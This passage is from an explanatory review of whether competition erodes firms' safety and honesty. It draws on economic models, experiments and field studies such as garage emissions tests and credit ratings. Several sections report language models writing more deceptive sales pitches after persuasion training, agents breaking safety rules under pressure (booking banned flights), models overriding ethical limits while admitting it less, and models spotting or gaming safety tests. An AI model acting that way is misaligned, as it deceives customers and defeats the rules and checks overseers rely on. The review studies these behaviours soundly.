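If nothing restrains the experts and they meet each buyer only once, they always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers expect this. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average. Competition drives the price down to 3, the lowest whole number at which an expert makes a profit, so the buyer gains 2 and the expert 1, for a total of 3. Honest treatment would cost 4 on average and always work, for a total gain of 6. Competition lowers the price without making the experts honest, and the theory predicts the same for automated advice.

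If liability required experts to solve every problem, a price of 5 would leave their profit at 1 and raise buyers' gain from 2 to 5.

Erlei also ran this market with people and with large language models. When language models played both experts and buyers and there was no liability, no trade succeeded, because the experts set high prices and the buyers distrusted them. Human experts were more honest than the theory predicts, so a firm that replaces them with a model may lose some honesty that it never had to pay for. The firm still has a reason to replace them, since the language models earned more than human experts, at the buyers' expense.

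A language model's objective can be written down, unlike an employee's motives. When human experts could choose an objective for a model to pursue on their behalf, many chose the total benefit over their own profit. If buyers could see the choice, these experts won customers from selfish ones and the market worked well, but the improvement disappeared if the choice was hidden. Erlei adds that regulation may be needed to make such disclosures believable.

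Some experts who sell credence goods are dishonest, and some are less able than others. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) assumes that many of the less able experts' mistakes are easy to fix. If so, an algorithm should eliminate most of them. A learned model could therefore improve the advice of an honest but incompetent expert, even when customers can't tell good advice from bad.

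When a product harms people who didn't buy it, they can't punish the firm by switching to a competitor. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that assesses the risk of releasing people before trial. If the software is biased, it is more likely to harm the accused than the buyer. Such harm is an externality, so a firm may neglect it even without competitors. Competition can increase this neglect if buyers prefer the less safe product. For example, a car that brakes automatically for every possible obstacle may protect pedestrians, but its passengers may prefer a smoother ride.

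If a lender's model rejects loan applicants who would have repaid, a rival with a better model can profit by lending to them. More competition therefore helps these applicants, but only if the lenders' models make different mistakes. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warn that businesses building on the same large AI model can all inherit its errors. Lenders that share a model might therefore all wrongly reject the same applicants.

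### Newcomers with less to lose

An established firm has more reputation to lose from releasing an unsafe model than a newcomer does. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) study how this difference affects competition between two companies that train machine-learning models. Each company labels some of its training data with the answers that perform best and the rest with the safest answers. The two sets of answers partly conflict, so making a model safer also makes it perform worse.

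Each company aims for the best performance it can reach without exceeding a limit on safety violations, beyond which its reputation suffers. The incumbent has the stricter limit because large companies attract more attention from regulators and the public. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data the newcomer needs to match the incumbent's performance.

If the newcomer has no safety limit, it needs only a finite amount of data to compete, even when the incumbent has infinite data. More data reduces the errors that come from having seen too few examples, but the incumbent still loses performance by training on safer answers.

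When the incumbent has a finite amount of data, the amount the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to it, then more slowly, and eventually stops growing. In the middle stage, it grows with the incumbent's data raised to the power of 0.75, based on a value estimated from language models. If the incumbent collects 16 times as much data during this stage, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much as before.

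This advantage depends on how far apart the two safety limits are. Suppose the incumbent has infinite data and the newcomer also has a limit, but a looser one. If the performance gain that the looser limit would give with unlimited data is halved, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, or at least 15 times as much when the gain is already small. The newcomer also benefits less from a loose limit when safety and performance conflict less.

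Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies could make the market more competitive but reduce safety, which they call a race to the bottom. In their model, safety declines because customers move from the incumbent to a less safe competitor. The incumbent keeps to its safety limit, and neither company weakens a commitment. The model doesn't address whether the incumbent would eventually relax its limit to win customers back.

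It also assumes that users choose the model that performs best. Shapiro makes nearly the opposite assumption, that customers expect the lowest quality from an unknown firm and pay only a matching price until it has proved itself. A newcomer therefore gains most from lower standards when customers can't see the harm or don't suffer it themselves.

Keeping newcomers out of the market could make AI safer or more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek argue that companies in a concentrated market may give more weight to the risks they create and feel less pressure to rush releases or cut safety research. But customers with few alternatives have less power to demand quality, and a dominant company can use its profits to develop more powerful and potentially more dangerous models sooner.

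### What liability and regulation change

Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market early, so Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that liability, regulation and market forces make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies face weaker versions of the same three pressures.

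Partial liability can change a firm's decision. In the earlier example, reviews cost $0.4 million a year and prevent $3 million of harm, so they pay for themselves once the firm bears more than about 13% of the harm. A firm that bears 10% is close to that threshold. Rivals that face the same liability gain nothing by dropping their own reviews. Vipra and Korinek recommend applying the same liability and professional rules to AI as to human services. If the rules for AI were weaker, a firm could reduce the share of harm it bears just by automating.

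A minimum standard reduces what a firm can save by cheating. If regulators enforced reviews worth at least $300,000 a year, the firm that promised $400,000 could save only $100,000 by breaking its word. With a 5% chance of discovery, the profit needed to keep it honest would fall from $800,000 to $200,000. Shapiro finds that even the best standard removes some cheaper products that customers would have preferred.

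Penalties can also change how rivals respond to each other. Askell and colleagues analyse this as a game in which each company either maintains an acceptable level of safety or doesn't. The table gives made-up yearly profits, in millions of dollars, for one of two identical lenders.

| | Rival keeps its reviews | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reviews | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Drop reviews, no penalty | 2.4 | 1.8 |
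| Drop reviews, expected penalty of 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Drop reviews, expected penalty of 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Without a penalty, each lender earns more by dropping its reviews, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both kept them than if both dropped them. With an expected penalty of 0.7, each keeps its reviews whatever the other does. With an expected penalty of 0.5, a lender keeps its reviews only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The outcome then depends on whether the lenders trust each other, and companies can build that trust by being open about what they do.

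An industry can try to create this trust through its own safety body. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

Askell and colleagues give several reasons why these remedies may work poorly for AI. Regulators who can't measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient. Bengio and colleagues say testing before release has since become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to blame on one company, and others could cost more than any company can pay. Courts may also act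 too late if AI develops very quickly.

They also acknowledge limits to their analysis of competition. Some researchers argue that companies entering a market later often do better than the first to enter. Real companies can also invest a little more or less in safety, rather than either cooperating or not, and may cut that investment without foreseeing the consequences. Rivals may be unable to tell whether a company has kept an agreement. For example, two lenders could promise each other to review every loan refusal without settling whether a 30-second review counts.

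## Experiments with people and with learned models

Experiments can test some of the assumptions behind formal models, for example that people take more risks when a rival does, or that customers won't pay to protect strangers. The participants in the experiments below are students, paid online volunteers, or language models, which are learned models that write text.

### People in a race

The race models predict that a developer becomes less careful when a rival is close behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them. The two participants in each pair ran rival companies that were developing a technology.

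In every round, both participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more money immediately. If the rival chose Safe, an Unsafe move paid 2.4 units and a Safe move paid 1. If the rival chose Unsafe, they paid 2 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Participants could see the rival's previous move and how far each company had got.

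The company that had gone further at the end won a prize of 100 units, and companies that tied shared it. A company that won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, for example, a company that chose Unsafe in a third of its rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

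Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% ceiling, and they expected people's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict their choices in the race. But participants chose Unsafe about equally often under the two ceilings, and their gambling choices didn't predict their choices in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% ceiling later, after results from a revised model suggested that it would make a clearer difference. Participants chose Unsafe more often under this ceiling, by about a third of a standard deviation.

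The size of the prize may explain why the higher ceilings made so little difference. The table shows one company's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

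A single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize from a rival that never makes one, and it carries only a 10% risk even under the 90% ceiling. The ceiling therefore has little effect on the temptation to get slightly ahead, but it has a large effect on what both companies lose if both keep choosing Unsafe. Under the 10% ceiling, two companies that always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two that always choose Safe, so unsafe play there harms neither company on average.

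After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the participant's own first move. For a participant who had just played Safe in a race of average closeness, the odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. For example, a 50% chance would become about 65%.

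In another analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. The odds were then only 1.3 times as high, and the difference could be due to chance. They also warn that these results are associations. Each player's move depends on everything that has happened in the race so far, so the rival's last move may not have caused it.

The evidence about falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when first moves were excluded. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the same analysis implies that those who were ahead chose Unsafe again slightly more often. One likely reason is that people who often choose Unsafe get ahead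 by doing so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their position from that of their habits.

A larger limitation is that every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the study compares levels of risk within a race but has no condition without a race. Participants without a rival might have chosen Unsafe just as often, since it paid more than twice as much in every round. A researcher could test this by giving each company a fixed prize for finishing, regardless of what the other did. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, which is a reasonable reading of their results, but the experiment didn't vary that pressure.

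They also simulated populations of players in which successful strategies spread. Under both ceilings, the most successful strategy copied the rival's last move after the first round, but it started with Unsafe under the 60% ceiling and Safe under the 90% ceiling. Two players who both start with Safe and then copy each other never choose Unsafe, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace each other. Copying a rival can therefore spread either caution or recklessness, depending on how the race begins.

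### Comparing competition with no competition

To measure the effect of competition itself, a researcher has to give some participants a rival and others none. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, did this in 45 experiments at once. They asked research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one condition that included competition and one that didn't. They received 95 designs and selected 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs and conditions, about 400 to each design.

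The teams interpreted the question in very different ways. In one experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved in five minutes and received £0.10 for each. Those in the competitive condition also received £0.70 if they reported more than another participant, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, competitors tried to position more sliders than 24 other people to win £10, then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In a third, participants received symbolic medals for performance and could then increase or reduce each other's money.

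On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, and this one is less than half that size. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen participant who did not in about 52 of 100 comparisons, instead of the 50 expected if competition had no effect.

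The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about 1.6 times the average standard error of a single experiment. If these effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten reasonable designs would find that competition improves behaviour. In the standardised analysis, seven of the 45 experiments gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two gave at least suggestive evidence that it made behaviour better, and 36 were inconclusive. A single experiment on this question, even a well-conducted one, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

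A firm that cuts its testing usually hopes to gain an advantage over its rivals. The most similar experiments are the 26 in which bad behaviour helped participants win, as exaggeration did in the puzzle task. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these and the other experiments, but the comparison could have missed a moderate difference because it divided a small number of very different designs into groups.

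The true average effect may be even smaller than 0.086. In four experiments, dropout rates differed between the two conditions, which may have biased the comparison. The estimated effect for the other 41 is 0.066. The teams also rated each other's designs before the data came in, and only the lower-rated half of the designs gave suggestive evidence of a harmful effect.

### Paying to avoid harming others

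Many of these experiments measured cheating or generosity between participants, but the harm from a careless automated decision often falls on someone who had no part in the sale. In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked people to choose between €10 and the life of a mouse. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. The share willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less was larger among sellers in the market than among people who decided alone, and Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

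Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the traders had also bargained in ten rounds, while the people who decided alone did so once. To separate the effect of bargaining from that of repetition, the researchers had students in Zurich either bargain or decide alone, and either once or ten times. The students could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenter donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India.

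Bartling and colleagues reproduced the original difference, but found that it was caused by repetition rather than bargaining. Because of this confounder, the original experiment could easily have been mistaken for evidence that markets make people callous. Repetition may matter for firms too, since a loan officer who can skip a review faces the same temptation many times a day, whether or not the bank has competitors.

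In both experiments, participants could trade only by causing harm. A firm can usually sell a safer product if it accepts a higher cost. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2015) added this option. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who stayed in these roles for 24 rounds. Sellers could offer a product that cost nothing to make but took 60 units from a bystander, or one that cost 10 to make and harmed nobody. Both were worth 50 to a buyer. Because there were more sellers than buyers and each seller could sell only one product, in every round at least one seller earned nothing.

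The harmless product made up about 45% of sales, and its share stayed stable over the 24 rounds, although it would have disappeared if everyone had cared only about money. Buyers paid a premium that covered part of its extra cost of 10, so buyers and sellers shared the cost of protecting the bystanders.

Bartling and Weber then added more sellers. Prices fell, but the harmless product's share of sales and the extra amount buyers paid for it both rose slightly. They suggest that buyers who save money on the product are more willing to spend some of the savings on avoiding harm. Shleifer argued that lower prices leave an ethical owner with less money to spend on good conduct, but in this experiment the customers' savings may have offset that effect.

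This protection costs about as much, relative to the harm it prevents, as human review does in the earlier lending example, but the lender's customers know less than the buyers in Bartling and Weber's basic market, who could see which product was harmful. When buyers had to look this up, the harmless product lost only a little of its share, and slightly more if looking it up cost money. A borrower cannot look up whether a lender's employees spend 30 minutes or 30 seconds on each review.

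About 55% of sales still harmed a bystander, even though each of these sales destroyed more value than it created. Bartling and Weber compared the buyers with people who faced the same options and payoffs outside a market, and these people chose the harmless option only slightly more often. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from people's ordinary willingness to put their own money first, which would also be present without competition.

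### Training models to win customers

When a learned model makes a firm's decisions or writes its sales pitches, its training matters as well as the managers' intentions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. A model wrote two competing messages about the same Amazon product, congressional candidate or news story. Another language model played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose a message and explained why.

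El and Zou then trained the model further on the messages the majority had preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought about the two messages. Throughout, the model's instructions were to stay truthful and keep to the facts it had been given.

The table shows the results of the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points. El and Zou measured deception by having another language model check each message against the facts.

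| | Gain in wins | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often after training and wrote fewer false posts.

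El and Zou's summary makes the effects look larger because it reports relative increases. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

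The increases in misleading sales pitches are also small in absolute terms. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 and Llama's from about 23 to 27. When they repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches again became more common, by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly less common.

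El and Zou also showed people 925 pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's description 56% of the time, nearly the same rate as the simulated customers, so the training also made the model more persuasive to people. El and Zou note that real customers might punish false claims more than simulated ones do, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

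This experiment suggests how a safety commitment could weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. A firm could keep instructing its model to be truthful but train it on whatever sells best, and end up with more false claims while its managers might notice only the better sales figures.

The experiment is weaker evidence about competition because El and Zou had no comparison group of models that learned from the same audience without competing. A monopolist also wants its sales pitches to persuade more people, and could train a model in the same way. They found an effect of rewarding persuasion. Competition would add to that effect if firms with rivals trained their models harder for sales or spent less on checking the results.

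*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of competition by comparing ordinary debates between language models with debates in which a prompt explicitly made them compete. In the ordinary debates, the models exaggerated their own merits a little. In the competitive ones, they exaggerated much more and became inflammatory and aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive model and ChatGPT-4o the least. The comparison shows that competitive instructions change how models behave, but the models may be doing what the prompt suggests, and they might act differently if they began to lose customers without being told to compete.

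Cutting corners doesn't necessarily help a model win. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested language models in a simulated economy, both under financial stress and in a tournament against each other. Some models knowingly overrode ethical limits in the tournament, but the two that won it, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4, behaved safely. Mistral Large often behaved badly, and a measure of how far it acknowledged this fell from 55% in normal conditions to 31% under financial stress and 18% in the tournament. A firm that relied on the model's own explanations to catch misconduct would therefore have found it hardest to supervise when it was competing.

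### Breaking rules without a rival

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave AI agents tasks in which a safety rule conflicted with what the user wanted. These agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks in several steps and use tools such as search engines or booking systems. In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00, but a rule prohibited flights. The agent looked up trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception. When nothing suggested that the trip was urgent, it refused and explained that no permitted route would arrive in time.

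| | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |

All the models followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents strategically give up safety to achieve their goals. That fits GPT-4o, which achieved more goals while breaking more rules. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, since that model achieved fewer goals and also broke more rules. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not help. Its compliance fell by 18 percentage points under pressure, compared with 17 without the self-criticism.

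The pressure in these experiments came from deadlines, small budgets, unreliable tools and insistent users. None of it came from a rival, and a monopolist's agent would face the same difficulties, so the results are not evidence that competition makes AI agents less safe. But if an insurer promises decisions within an hour because a competitor does, its agent has a tighter deadline, and Jiang and Tang's results suggest how that may affect the agent's compliance. The experiments do not show whether competition leads insurers to set such deadlines.

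A firm may also be able to reduce the problem without slowing down. Jiang and Tang separated the part of the agent that makes decisions from the messages about urgency and failing tools. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance then fell by 13 percentage points instead of 22, and GPT-4o's by 15 instead of 17.

### From participants to firms

Unlike these participants, the managers of a lender or an AI developer decide in groups, with legal advice, and mostly with other people's money. A student in Zurich could gain at most 20 francs by refusing a donation, while an executive may gain a bonus or lose a career. Higher stakes could make managers more tempted to cut corners or more afraid of being caught, so it isn't clear which way the small sums bias the results.

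The people in online experiments also compete with strangers, which Huber and colleagues point out could affect how much they care about winning. Of the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis, 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and probably few had run a technology company. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between two groups of such people, but it doesn't make them more like managers.

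In most of these experiments, no firm goes out of business. Several economic arguments about competition depend on what happens to careful firms over years, which a session of an hour or two can't reproduce. Suppose 100 lenders promise to review every refusal, and only three stop because of competition. In an experiment, that would be a small effect. But if those three can then charge less and attract a third of all borrowers, those borrowers lose the protection. The three lenders could also lose so much money on bad loans that they close, which would reverse the effect.

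The race and market experiments also measure how carefully people behave, not whether they keep a commitment. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race never promised to play Safe, and Bartling and Weber's sellers never promised to offer the harmless product. People may behave better once they have made a promise, particularly if others can check whether they keep it. A more direct experiment would ask participants to promise to take a costly precaution, give only some of them a rival, and let participants break the promise without being seen.

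Language models could be used to simulate firms in experiments because they cost less than human participants and can play thousands of rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested whether they understand the AI race well enough for this. Models from seven providers or versions played races with two to five companies. They could often repeat the rules correctly but were worse at keeping track of the race or calculating what a move was worth. Their choices could change when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or altered the answer format, even though the rules stayed the same.

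The models also differed widely in how they responded to rivals and to being ahead or behind, which their average behaviour did not show. Their answers about what a cautious chief executive would do might depend on which model was used and how the question was laid out, so a simulated race of this kind is a poor substitute for a study of managers.

These objections are weaker when a firm plans to use the model itself. A shop could train and deploy a sales model the way El and Zou did, so theirs doesn't stand in for a salesperson. The main doubt is then whether the test resembles real use. El and Zou's models were small, and Jiang and Tang's date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. A lender could run a more relevant test by training one copy of its own system to win borrowers from a competing lender and another to make the same loans with no competitor, then counting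 how many creditworthy applicants each copy refused.

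## Competition and corner-cutting in other industries

In car inspection, credit ratings, software and hospitals, economists have used years of records to compare how well firms did their work with how many rivals they had. Comparable studies of automated decisions are rare.

Most of the studies compare places, industries or periods that had more competition with others that had less. Competition was not randomly assigned, so the reliability of each study's findings depends largely on how well it rules out other differences between the groups it compares.

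### Garages that want drivers to come back

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. The driver chooses the garage and wants the car to pass, but a false pass harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. They benefit from satisfying a driver mainly through later repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

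The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage and area. With each additional rival, the pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars fail, so this amounts to about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seems to have about three times the average effect.

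Areas with more competition might have higher pass rates because their cars are cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues looked at a way of cheating that works better on some cars than on others. The test reads a computer in the car that records faults. A mechanic can erase the record just before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which are set again only after a good deal of driving. New York let cars built from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two indicators unset but allowed newer cars only one, so erasing the record worked more often on the older cars. With each additional rival, the pass rate of the older cars was 0.25 percentage points higher, while that of the newer cars barely changed.

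This is the best evidence in the study that garages were cheating, since a difference between neighbourhoods should affect both groups of cars. It isn't conclusive, because older cars fail more often, so anything that helps cars pass, including better maintenance, would affect them more.

Bennett and colleagues also checked 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These garages don't compete for drivers, and their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points with each extra neighbour, nine times the size of the 0.089-point rise in the main result. Bennett and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, and it counts against the idea that mechanics in crowded areas pass more cars because they learn tricks from each other. But if location mattered only through competition, the figure should have been close to zero.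 Something else about crowded areas seems to make fleet vehicles fail more often. If the same is true of ordinary cars, the real effect of competition is larger than 0.089 points.

Competition had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.29 percentage points at garages in their first year, compared with 0.07 at established garages. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a race to the bottom, which would fit Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, in which newcomers have less reputation to lose. By the same estimates, however, a newcomer with no rivals nearby has a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established garage in the same position. The newcomer becomes more lenient than the established garage only when each has five or more rivals nearby, and the average garage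 has 1.6.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 of the 28 million tests ended in a pass because of competition. They put the extra pollution at the equivalent of a million cars, but they assume that the wrongly passed cars are among the very worst polluters on the road. They acknowledge that their results can't definitively establish cause and effect.

The computerised test was an attempt to limit cheating. New York began using it in 2004, and regulators consider it harder to manipulate than the older tailpipe test because it leaves the mechanic less discretion. But garages had the same reason to cheat as before, and they found ways around the new test. In Atlanta, inspectors passed 1,400 defective cars in five months by collecting the data from a different car.

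### Rating agencies and the companies that pay them

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The company wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply, while investors, who use the ratings for free, want an accurate one. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

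Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how the two older agencies responded to Fitch's growth. They used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. From 1995–2000 to 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in a group that includes airlines, shipping and trucking.

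Becker and Milbourn found that the older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had grown more. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings of companies averaged 0.19 steps higher, as if about one company in five had moved up a step, such as from A− to A. The effect was smaller when the researchers followed the same companies over time (about one in nine) and for individual bonds (one in 17).

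Investors could adjust to generally higher ratings if they all knew about the change, but the ratings also became worse at separating risky companies from safe ones. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. These ratios come from one of several versions of the analysis, and they depend on few events, since only about 1% of the 18,651 observations (roughly 190) preceded a default.

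Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so Fitch's growth there doesn't seem to reflect defaults being harder to predict. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays them, so companies had little room to shop around for the most lenient agency. Ratings also rose more for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

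They conclude that competition most likely weakened the credit rating agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Agencies often rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it falls due, so a poor rating may not come to light for years. As in Klein and Leffler's model, an agency will then pay for accuracy only if it expects enough profit from future business. If so, competition eroded the standard without altering its wording, since an agency can rate bonds more generously without changing its published definition of an A.

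Other researchers dispute the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry features that might affect both. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share between 2000 and 2016. They gave lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share, although DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes garages lenient.

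### Changing who hires the auditor

In both industries, the party that wants a good result chooses who will judge it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed a similar arrangement, in which industrial plants chose and paid the auditors for their mandatory pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher.

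For two years, researchers changed the audit rules for some plants. They assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor from a central fund, so the plant could no longer reward a favourable report. They also had some of the readings checked, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors then reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants a false clean report. The plants responded by polluting less.

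The study by Duflo and colleagues is the only field experiment among these, so its evidence of cause and effect is strong. However, it didn't vary the number of auditors, so it isn't a direct test of competition. It also changed several things at once, and the better reports may have come as much from the checks as from the new way of choosing and paying auditors. The study does show that auditors can report much more honestly when their customers no longer decide who gets the work.

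### Scientists in a hurry

Unlike garages and rating agencies, which compete for customers over many years, scientists often race to publish a discovery first, because whoever does gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied such races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database is unusually useful for studying these races because it has objective scores of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

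To identify which projects would attract the most competition, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each result. They based the predictions on facts available before a project started, such as the organism a protein comes from and how many papers already discussed the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th, in a sample of 20,434 structures.

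Teams were 60% more likely to race each other to solve the more promising structures, those of the proteins scientists most wanted to understand. Researchers finished these structures more than two months faster, in a field where the average project takes about a year and a half from collecting the data to depositing the structure. These first attempts were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

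Important proteins may also be harder to work on, which would lower quality even without competition. Adjusting for the size of the molecules made little difference. Hill and Stein compared ordinary researchers with government-funded groups that map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to hurry. The quality gap between promising structures and less promising ones was smaller in these groups. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the gap should have been the same for both kinds of researchers.

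The comparison isn't perfect, because the government-funded groups choose proteins for different reasons. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a competitive project. This supports the same explanation, though it measures what scientists expect to do rather than what they do. Competition may account for only part of the 0.7 standard deviation difference between promising and unpromising projects.

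Most of the lost quality came back when other teams later produced better versions of the same proteins. But a better version usually requires a new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and argue that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A company that releases an automated decision system too early can also repair it later, but people may have lost loans or treatment by then.

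### Faster and slower security patches

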